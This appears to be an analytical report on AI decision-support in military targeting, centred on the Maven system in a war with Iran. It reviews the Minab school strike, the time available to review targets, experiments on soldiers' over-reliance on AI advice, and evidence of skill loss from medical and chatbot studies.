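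The worst known error of the campaign came on its first day, when a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. More than 170 people died, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report in which US officials said that a continuing investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the school was in a former military building. An out-of-date record is therefore an obvious possible cause, and a staff working on paper could have made the same mistake.

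None of these accounts establishes whether Maven proposed the school as a target or who reviewed it. Defense One (2026) objects to early commentary that blamed a "Claude-based system", because the chatbot was only one part of Maven. That is a fair point about Claude but a weaker defence of Maven, since a system that puts recent images and lists of protected sites on one screen should make such an error easier to catch. If the staff used it for this strike, they either did not have the right information in front of them or did not act on it.

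Nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate for Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on its performance. Manson wants the military to publish how long staff spend on each decision and how many sources they use to confirm a target. The most candid official assessment dates from a 2024 conference, where Cogbill gave the system a "C" and warned that its models could mislead, as reported by AFCEA, a US association for military communications.

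### A thousand an hour

Probasco's 2024 study is the earliest clear source for the figure of 1,000 an hour. She wrote that army leaders hoped Maven would help firing units make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". This was a goal for the people using the software, and it included decisions to dismiss targets. Army Times correctly reported a goal of 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour, but its headline referred to 1,000 targets. Later accounts describe the system as generating 1,000 recommendations an hour, which presents the goal as a measured output. At the 18th Airborne Corps, "1,000 decisions an hour" was also the name of a regular check on the software's accuracy.

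Taken at face value, the rate would leave very little time for review. One person checking 1,000 recommendations in an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each would require about 83 people reviewing continuously. The 20-person cell from the exercises could spend 72 seconds on each if all 20 did nothing else.

The rates reported from actual use are much lower. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. After three weeks of war, US forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor. The table assumes reviewers work around the clock.

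| Rate | Per hour | Time for each, with one reviewer | Reviewers needed at once for five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Army's goal for decisions | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 83 |
| Reported capacity with language models, 5,000 a day | 208 | 17 seconds | 17 |
| Targets struck on the first day in Iran, 1,000 | 42 | 86 seconds | 3 or 4 |
| Targets struck after three weeks, 500 a day | 21 | 173 seconds | 2 |

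Staff also have to examine the candidates they reject. If they had examined ten candidates for each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day, at five minutes per candidate, they would have needed about 35 reviewers working at a time. A large headquarters can easily supply that many, and Central Command also had time before the war to study its fixed targets. With about 42 people working at a time, it could even have spent an hour on each target it struck. These figures therefore don't show that the reviews in Iran were hasty. But a commander who had to approve every strike alone would have been overwhelmed, so the quality of control depended on the people to whom the commander delegated the checking, and on what they did.

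An average also doesn't show how much the work varies from target to target. An analyst can dismiss a tractor labelled as a tank in two seconds but may need more than an hour to assess a building that used to be a barracks. A target the software finds while a missile crew is preparing to fire gets less time than either. According to GZERO, Manson worries that the steps before a commander's decision now move so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check them.

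### Options the commander never sees

More reviewers would not solve every problem, because they can review only what the software shows them. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) uses the title phrase for a way of working in which software determines which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them. Talbert is an Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US special operations forces.

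Suppose a line of trucks could be carrying either missiles or grain. A commander shows automation bias by seeing both explanations, and evidence for grain, but still accepting the software's ranking of missiles as more likely. In the triage trap, the software has already discarded the grain explanation and the screen shows a missile convoy, so even a careful, sceptical commander may have no reason to think of grain. Training officers to distrust the software's recommendations helps against automation bias but much less against the triage trap.

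Maven's public demonstrations suggest where this might happen. The screen compares weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, which helps a user decide how to attack. Waiting an hour or sending a drone for another look would appear only if the designers had included those options. A good commander will consider waiting anyway, but the display makes it easier to pick one of the aircraft shown than to hold off.

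Talbert offers little direct evidence that the trap has caused a wrong strike. His clearest historical case is from 2003, when US Patriot missile crews trusted their system's automatic classifications and helped to shoot down two friendly aircraft. He concedes that the crews could see the contrary evidence, which makes this a case of automation bias rather than the trap. A training exercise in which he played on the enemy side is a better example. An AI system was monitoring hotel cameras for a person who slipped out of a side door in a simple disguise, with head lowered. The system ranked that camera's footage low and promoted more confident matches from elsewhere. After another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the video by hand and recognized the person's uneven walk. One exercise proves little, but it shows how the trap works and that people can escape it if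 they can still view the raw footage.

Talbert's remedies include having different people find targets and authorize strikes. Analysts would record their own judgment before seeing how confident the software is, and whoever authorizes a strike would have to explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. Rejecting a target should also take no more clicks than approving it. These are sensible measures against careless approval, but they all come after the software has made its selection. Talbert accepts that they cannot fully prevent the trap, so he also wants military doctrine to specify when a system must display rival explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty. As a simple check, an army could also give analysts a random sample each day of what the software ranked low and count how often they find something a commander should have seen.

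### The safer way to be wrong

Even an officer who sees every option may have a personal reason to follow the software. Commanders who trust their own judgment and get it wrong may look negligent, while those who make a mistake by following the software can say in their defense that they used the most advanced tool available. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, describes this problem in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, and names Maven as one of the systems that could create it.

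A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Let *q* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong, *F* the blame for following it when it is wrong, and *O* the blame for overruling it when it is right. The expected blame is *q* × *F* for following the machine and (1 − *q*) × *O* for overruling it. An officer who cared only about blame would overrule the machine when *q* was greater than *O* / (*O* + *F*). If both mistakes bring equal blame, this threshold is 50%. If overruling wrongly brings four times as much blame, the threshold rises to 80%, and such an officer would approve the machine's recommendation even when 70% sure that it was wrong.

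This officer doesn't overtrust the machine. Better training on its weaknesses would raise *q* in the right cases but not change the incentive, so the remedy has to come from the people who investigate mistakes and decide on promotions.

Hay's argument is plausible, but he supports it with a general study of people who rely heavily on AI and cites no case of an officer punished for overruling a targeting system. Officers may also face more blame for following a recommendation than for overruling it. Overruling a recommended strike usually means holding fire. If that is a mistake, an enemy escapes and perhaps nobody ever finds out, whereas wrongly following the recommendation may kill a school full of children. An officer who fears an inquiry might then reject too many targets. The incentive Hay describes should be strongest when software warns of a threat to the officer's own troops. If an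 officer dismisses a warning about a rocket launcher that then kills 12 soldiers, investigators will have a record of both the warning and the dismissal.

That record could also protect officers who use good judgment. Manson reports an argument that systems like Maven may improve accountability, because they tag every piece of data and let investigators trace what happened. Investigators could use the record to find an officer who overruled the machine, or one who approved a target without opening the evidence. How this affects other officers' decisions depends on which of these investigators treat as misconduct.

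### Human staffs filter too

Commanders have never seen all the options, because their staffs decide which reports to pass up and which plans to present. A tired major can leave the best plan out of a briefing without the commander knowing, just as a program can. Talbert acknowledges that the failure is not new and says that AI speeds up pressures armies already had.

The older way of working also left out a great deal, and in some cases the software gives people more to choose from. Cukor has said that before these tools, his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Lack of time also filtered what analysts saw, and did so arbitrarily, because some drone video went unwatched. Lawfare recounts that merging data from several sources revealed that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times. The person in the Somali bushes was visible on the screen,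 but only the software picked the figure out.

People with simpler equipment also make fatal mistakes. Manson describes a 2001 air strike in Afghanistan that involved no AI and had a human in the loop throughout. US troops were calling in the strike when their targeting device's battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had reset the coordinates to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans.

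Human staffs also filter information and make mistakes, so critics of Maven have to show that its filtering is worse or harder to correct. There are some grounds for thinking it is harder to correct. A commander can ask an intelligence officer what was left out of a briefing and why, and an officer who has argued about it with colleagues may give a useful answer. A cell of 20 has fewer people to have that argument than a staff of 2,000, though a large staff can also agree on a mistake.

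Human errors also vary more from one headquarters to the next. If all commands use the same model, they may all overlook the same thing, and an enemy who discovers this can exploit it everywhere. Talbert cites published accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoy guns and misleading movements drew the opposing side's strikes while the real forces manoeuvred freely. Armies used dummy tanks to fool human observers long before AI, but they had to fool each observer separately.

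## Experiments on whether soldiers over-trust AI advice

An officer who approves a machine's recommendation may be deferring to the machine or may agree with it, and it is seldom clear from the records of a real strike which is true. Researchers can tell in an experiment, because they know when the advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it anyway. Few such experiments have used soldiers, and the two most relevant date from 2026. In one, American cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as civilians of the same age did. In the other, Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the information came from a machine than when it came from a person. Neither group showed the automatic approval that critics fear, but no lives were at stake in either experiment.

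### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin ran their experiment at West Point in May 2025. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the experiment for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compares the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who did an identical experiment in 2022. The researchers chose these civilians from a much larger sample because they were 25 or younger and had attended university.

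Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. A guide showed three features that distinguish the two sides' planes: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback, participants played ten test rounds. The first five allowed 10 seconds and partly hid the features, but a careful participant could still work out the answer. The last five allowed 7 seconds and hid one feature completely, so nobody could be certain.

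In each test round, the participant gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed team member, and then kept or changed the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In about one round in nine, no recommendation arrived and the first answer stood.

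The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians in both sets of figures the paper reports. The rates are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in its summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text.

The cadets also paid more attention than the young civilians to how well tested the adviser was. According to the figures in the text, cadets switched 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. They switched almost as often after advice from a human (6.1%) as after advice from an AI (6.5%). For the young civilians, neither the testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference. The cadets' habit was sensible, since testing is normally a better guide to accuracy than whether the adviser is a machine, but it could not help them here because the well-tested advisers were wrong just as often as the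 others.

### Following right advice and following wrong advice

A person who changes an answer after seeing AI advice may be right to do so. Many studies of AI advice measure what *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction, which is the number of times a person switches to agree with the system divided by the number of times the two initially disagreed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such a figure describes how much people rely on advice but not whether they should.

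To find that out, researchers have to split the disagreements according to who was right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) calculates two rates:

- *r* = switches to right advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the advice was right
- *w* = switches to wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong

A high *w* means overreliance, and a low *r* means the person is rejecting good advice. Dividing *r* by *w* shows how well someone tells good advice from bad. Suppose four officers each disagree with a machine 200 times, and the machine is right in 100 of those cases.

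| Officer | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | *r* ÷ *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows almost everything | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Ignores almost everything | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Checks well and acts on it | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Checks well but seldom budges | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The first two officers behave in opposite ways but get the same ratio, because neither can tell good advice from bad. The last officer can, but still rejects 92 correct recommendations. Anyone using the ratio therefore also needs both rates. The ratio also misses cases where an officer makes the same mistake as the machine, because there is no disagreement to count.

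The scores also depend on how often the machine is right. If it were right in 180 of the 200 disagreements, the officer who follows almost all its advice would finish with 164 correct answers, and the one who checks it well would finish with 160. Following a very accurate machine without much thought can therefore produce a high score. But the first officer would accept 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations, and the careful one only four. If each accepted error is a strike on the wrong house, the total score is a poor guide to who did better.

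Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin made a similar split for the easier rounds with AI advice. Civilians switched to wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%), and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%). These percentages understate overreliance because roughly half of the rounds contained right advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimate that civilians followed the advice in 18.2% of the rounds where it was wrong, and cadets in 8.3%. These estimates are quite uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for cadets is 4.4% to 12.1%), but the two groups' intervals do not overlap.

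Even these rates are a little low, because they include people who had already picked the wrong answer and so could not switch to it. Excluding those people would probably raise the civilians' rate more, because civilians were worse at the task.

The reported figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. The paper reports it in 45.1% of the same rounds for civilians and 44.4% for cadets, and concludes that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The counts do not really support this. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about four rounds out of nine, so cadets received advice in roughly 520 easier rounds. The paper's total of 516 must therefore include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. The advice would have been right in about 258 of them, and the paper counts 229 of those as aversion.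 Cadets are unlikely to have rejected correct advice about an aircraft they could see nearly nine times out of ten. In most of those rounds, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and kept it.

The two groups may have used the advice differently despite their similar percentages. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and civilians only 52%, so more of the cadets' unchanged answers probably matched the AI's advice. If so, the cadets ignored good advice less often than the civilians did.

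Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as accepting wrong advice. The paper's example is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

### Did training make the difference?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and the researchers suggest, but say they cannot prove, that this education and military training made the cadets more discerning. The cadets did know more about AI than the public. Of the 236 cadets, 33 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people in the original public sample. The cadets were also warier. Among civilians, the share who thought AI more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed,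 while among cadets it was seven points smaller.

But the paper's own statistical model fits poorly with this explanation. When the model controlled for each person's group, neither knowledge and experience of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. If AI education protected the cadets, the better-informed people within each group should have made fewer such mistakes. With only 870 rounds of data, the model could have missed a modest effect, but it showed no sign of one.

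The cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets all attended one selective American academy and may have tried harder. They also took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become common. The researchers reply that recognizing a wing shape is no easier in 2025 than it was in 2022, but this does not account for changes in people's attitudes to AI advice.

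A better test would give AI training to a randomly chosen half of a class and then compare the two halves. Horowitz was more modest in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), where he thought training could be effective but said that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The article also describes the error that cadets avoided as trusting a mistaken chatbot, but the experiment had no chatbot. The AI appeared only as a sentence on the screen giving its verdict and how well tested it was, and participants could not ask it anything.

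### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, used a much more realistic setting. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system in use for military targeting, and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. This is almost certainly the study that Shereshevsky ran with the political scientist Michael Gross and the security researcher Ryan Shandler. The University of Haifa's page for their project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, gives the research question as whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from an AI because it seems objective, or rely more on human analysts because they worry about the AI's limits and about who would answer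 for its mistakes.

Participants judged proposed strikes using information from either human intelligence officers or the decision-support system. According to Shereshevsky, they were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from humans, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information eliminated the gap, and the team found no evidence of automation bias. The abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted on his blog in *AI for Military Support*, calls the first result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". It gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so the gap could be small even if the evidence for it is strong.

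With two thousand serving personnel and a copy of a real system, this experiment came closer than the others to an actual targeting cell. But comparing how people treat machine and human advice does not show whether they can tell right advice from wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60% of the proposed strikes deserved approval, and that participants approved 80% of the strikes proposed by human officers and 70% of those proposed by the machine. They would be more sceptical of the machine but would still approve too many of its strikes. Lower approval for the machine rules out the special deference to machines that many critics have in mind, but not overreliance.

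"Aversion" is the right word only if the machine's recommendations were better than the participants' own judgment. An officer who holds back from a machine-recommended strike because many civilians might die and nobody has explained the recommendation may be exercising good judgment. The gap could equally come from participants trusting the human officers too much, as the officers' information was no better explained.

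The result does not necessarily contradict reports that Israeli officers in Gaza approved names in 20 seconds, because those officers reportedly had permission to adopt the machine's list, while the experiment tested people who were free to judge for themselves. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the participants also behaved better than usual because researchers were watching.

### What explanations do

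The second Israeli experiment added explanatory information to the recommendations. Another of Schneier's readers, summarizing the paper, says each strike scenario included three points of source data. The researchers report that such features reduced the aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the machine's advice.

That is encouraging, but an explanation could close the gap in two ways. It could give people something to check, so that they approve the sound recommendations and still reject the rest. Or it could make every recommendation look better founded, so that they approve more of the unsound ones as well. Suppose the screen shows that a militant's phone spent the night in a certain house. This explains why the software picked the house, and it will reassure many officers. But if the militant has given the phone to his brother, the target is wrong even though the explanation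 is accurate.

Researchers could separate the two effects by attaching equally detailed explanations to right and wrong recommendations and checking whether *r* rises while *w* does not. The change in approvals that Shereshevsky describes cannot separate them because it does not distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

Drawing on earlier research outside the military, *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that explanations that are too simple or demand too much mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI. The designs that best reduce automation bias make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. On a targeting screen, a button that opens the original drone footage would therefore probably help more than a paragraph explaining the AI's output.

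### The 2022 survey and its curve

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from an earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Sweden. Most earlier experiments on automation bias had been small, American and not about military tasks.

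Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, beginners to trust it too much, and experienced people to fall somewhere in between. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with limited knowledge of a subject to overrate what they know. The researchers combined each person's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and knowledge about it into a score between 0 and 1, then looked at how often people with different scores changed their answer after advice from the AI.

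The results followed the predicted curve. People with the lowest scores switched an estimated 20% of the time, those in the middle up to 25%, and those at the top 16%. The curve was more pronounced for familiarity alone, with switching rising from 19% to 29% and then falling to 22%. Skill also mattered. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right. This seems sensible, since the people who did worst in practice most needed help.

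The downward side of the curve is uncertain. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 and nobody scored much above 0.86, so the figure of 16% for highly experienced people rests on very few of them, possibly none. The coefficients in the 2023 version give 16% only at a score of 1.0, and about 19% at the highest scores in the sample. The same coefficients put the peak at about 0.42. The West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale, which would place them near the point of greatest reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* argues that they are safely beyond it, and the raw averages, which peak at about 0.2, fit that argument better.

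A larger problem is that the curve counts all switches, including those that corrected a mistake. Half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, so with two possible answers they were no more accurate than a coin toss, and anyone who could do better than chance would have done best to ignore them. Participants had no way of knowing this, and those who read that the algorithm had been extensively tested were not foolish to follow it. The curve therefore shows who relies more on AI, but it does not establish that its peak represents "automation bias".

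In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn look at the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Among people who did poorly during practice, about half of these switches were improvements for those with a low AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the highest. These results are better evidence than the curve is that experience with AI helps people use its advice well. They don't show that a training course would do the same, because people who seek out AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

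### What senior officers say they trust

The cadets may command battalions in fifteen or twenty years. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers much closer to high command, who were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. *Trust but Verify*, his earlier account of the same survey for the Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 usable responses and describes them as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military as a whole.

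Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the numbers of civilians killed and American soldiers saved, and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the rating. Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, but the original scale is easier to read.

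Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on officers' trust. Trust averaged 2.9, just below the neutral midpoint, when the number of deaths was highest, about 1.2 points lower than when it was lowest. The most precise systems averaged 3.8 and the least precise 3.4. Fully autonomous systems averaged 3.4, compared with 3.7 for those that shared control with a human. International regulation raised trust by about 0.4 points compared with no regulation. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on land, in the air or in space, or on whether China and Russia had it too.

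These are reasonable preferences, and they count against the idea that officers like any technology they are given. But the survey gave officers no advice, so it could not test whether they would follow bad advice. An officer may sincerely say that autonomous strikes are untrustworthy and still accept a bad recommendation. The article also presents its findings as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those in a crisis, although the officers were rating equipment that an army uses in the field. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level to the other, which is possible but untested here.

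A follow-up in November 2023 was less encouraging than the West Point results. Nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities, took the same survey. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. West Point may teach AI better, or young officers may be more tolerant of errors in a survey than when they are looking at an aircraft.

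### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than they appear to. The Israeli team found no automation bias and the West Point team found some, but the Israeli comparison could detect bias only if people deferred to machines more than to other humans. By that standard, the cadets showed hardly any either, since they switched about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm. Likewise, an 8% chance of following wrong advice is low compared with the civilians' 18%, but a commander would still want to know about it.

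The remaining difference is that Israeli personnel cared whether the source was a machine, while the American cadets did not. The obvious explanation is the stakes. A wrong answer about a drawing of a plane has no consequences, whereas soldiers deciding on even an imaginary strike are asked to accept responsibility for deaths. Other research has found that people grow more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise, which fits the finding that the gap was widest where collateral damage was high.

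The evidence available to participants may matter as much as the stakes. The cadets could look at the aircraft and judge for themselves, so they had less need to consider where the advice came from. In the first Israeli experiment, participants had little besides the recommendation and its source, and they treated the two sources differently. In the second, participants had more to go on and treated the two sources alike, as the cadets had. If this is right, soldiers judge advice by its source when they lack the evidence to assess it directly. Hiding the aircraft from half of the cadets would be an easy way to test this.

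The participants differed as well. Many of the Israelis may have had experience of war or intelligence work. According to the reader who summarized the paper, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. That summary is weak evidence, but it suggests that approval depends on more than trust in software.

### Twelve minutes and ten aircraft

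The typical cadet finished the West Point survey in 12 minutes, after ten test decisions. A duty officer might handle hundreds in a day. Suppose a system makes 300 recommendations a day and 30 are wrong. At the cadets' rate of 8.3%, the officer would follow two or three of the wrong ones each day, and at the civilians' rate, five or six. Nobody knows whether cadets would still do as well in the tenth hour of a shift.

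None of the four studies deprived people of sleep or put them in danger, and Lushenko acknowledges that his survey leaves out the stress of a crisis, including anxiety and lack of sleep. The effect of stress is hard to guess. A tired officer might approve whatever is on the screen because checking takes effort, while a frightened one might overrule it, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

Long use could matter even more. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong half the time and nobody worked with it long enough to form a habit. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by health researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experiments with unreliable advice may therefore make people look more vigilant than they would be with a reliable system. Months of use might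 also weaken the skills officers need to spot mistakes.

The aircraft experiment also could not test whether people miss threats when the software raises no alarm, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. In a headquarters that relies on software to search its drone video, such misses may be more common than errors from following bad advice, and they leave no bad recommendation for an investigator to find.

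The experiments also leave out rank. Cadets could reject the algorithm's advice without disappointing anyone, but a captain who rejects a target may have to explain it to a colonel who wants 50 more by morning. If standing orders require officers to trust the system, a captain who follows it is obeying orders, not failing to pay attention. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin raise the problem of such orders and propose studying it with teams in a laboratory. A team could work a full shift with a system that is nearly always right, under a superior who presses for approvals, while the researchers insert wrong recommendations during the first and last hours.

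## Loss of basic skills in intelligence work and staff planning

None of the trust experiments lasted long enough to show what officers forget after years of working with a tool. Most evidence on skill loss comes from outside the armed forces. Experienced doctors in Poland found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after their clinics introduced it, although a later Norwegian trial found no such loss. The two military cases most often discussed are Israeli intelligence before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the use of language models to write plans. No one has published measurements of people's skills before and after the tools were introduced in either case.

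### How a reliable tool erodes skill

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation erodes operators' skills in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they can, and the operator stops practising them but must still watch the machine and take over when it fails. A more reliable machine leaves the operator without practice for longer. Failures usually happen in unusual situations, so the operator needs more skill than before automation, despite having lost some through lack of practice.

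Bainbridge also noticed that the first generation of operators hides the problem, because they learned to do the work by hand before it was automated and can draw on that skill for years. Their successors never had it. An army that adopts planning software today has colonels who learned to plan on paper, and it might not notice the problem until they retire.

A more reliable tool can be the better choice even if it erodes the staff's skills. Suppose, with invented figures, that a staff has 100 tasks. One tool fails on ten of them, which keeps the staff in practice, and they do 80% of those correctly by hand, leaving two errors. A better tool fails on only one, but the staff are so out of practice that they have a 20% chance of doing it correctly, leaving 0.8 errors on average.

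| | Tool that fails 10 times in 100 | Tool that fails once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work the staff get right | 80% | 20% |
| Tasks botched in normal use | 2 | 0.8 |
| Tasks botched if the tool is down for all 100 | 20 | 80 |

In normal use, the better tool more than makes up for the staff's lost skills. A hospital or a factory might reasonably accept that trade-off, because its equipment seldom fails all at once. An army's enemy will try to jam its network on the first day of an offensive and keep it jammed, so the bottom row of the table matters much more in the military than in most other professions.

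### Polish and Norwegian doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by drawing a box around anything suspicious. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the system switched on or off automatically according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

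The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged over 27 years of experience.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed that winter. The patients were slightly younger afterwards, though the fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Workload is a more serious rival explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the doctors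 mostly missed less dangerous growths. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design that leaves room for other explanations.

A Norwegian trial has since tested the question differently. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

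| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. But the experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they probably didn't rely on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors did gain, but about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The experienced group's result is also imprecise, since its confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one.

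The timing of the tests may explain the rest of the difference. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could be temporary, since they tested doctors after the AI had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Most of the Norwegian doctors then did dozens or hundreds of examinations without it, enough to get back into practice. An officer whose network fails during a battle is in the same position as the Polish doctors. Skills that take a month of practice to return would help later in a long war, but the officer would not have them at the start.

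Searching drone video is the military work most like a colonoscopy, because the analyst also watches moving images for something small and easy to miss. The analyst is, if anything, in a worse position than the doctor, because a conscript who serves only a few years may never acquire the skill, and an analyst who overlooks a rocket launcher may never find out. The colonoscopy results provide little evidence about writing plans, which is a different kind of work.

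### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments with language models come closer to planning because they involve reasoning, and their designs are stronger, but they are very short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, randomly gave some of 1,222 online participants an AI assistant and then took it away without warning. In the first of three experiments, participants did 12 fraction problems and then three more alone. The group given the assistant skipped more of the last three and solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the group that worked unaided throughout.

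That gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded people who solved very few of the early problems, and the assistant would have helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. In the second experiment, they tested participants beforehand to prevent this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, it was 76% against 89%.

The people who worked without the assistant probably did better because they had practised more that day, and because some of the others had got used to instant answers and did not feel like trying. A quarter of an hour is too short to forget how to add fractions. Participants earned the same whether they were right or wrong, so they had less reason to persist than an officer with a battalion waiting for orders. Still, people in the experiments stopped practising as soon as a tool could do the work for them, which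 shows how quickly Bainbridge's first step can happen.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of its users said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who worked alone. Because users chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for hints may have been more motivated, although the groups had scored similarly on the test beforehand.

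*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes related experiments. In one, programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, but the paper cautions that none of the experiments establishes a lasting loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The study more usefully found that people's scores with the AI overestimated what they could do without it. A general who judges a staff by the plans it writes with software would likewise overestimate how well it could plan unaided.

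Taken together, this is good evidence that people do worse immediately after losing a tool, but weak evidence that experienced professionals lose skills for long.

### Unit 8200 before the attack

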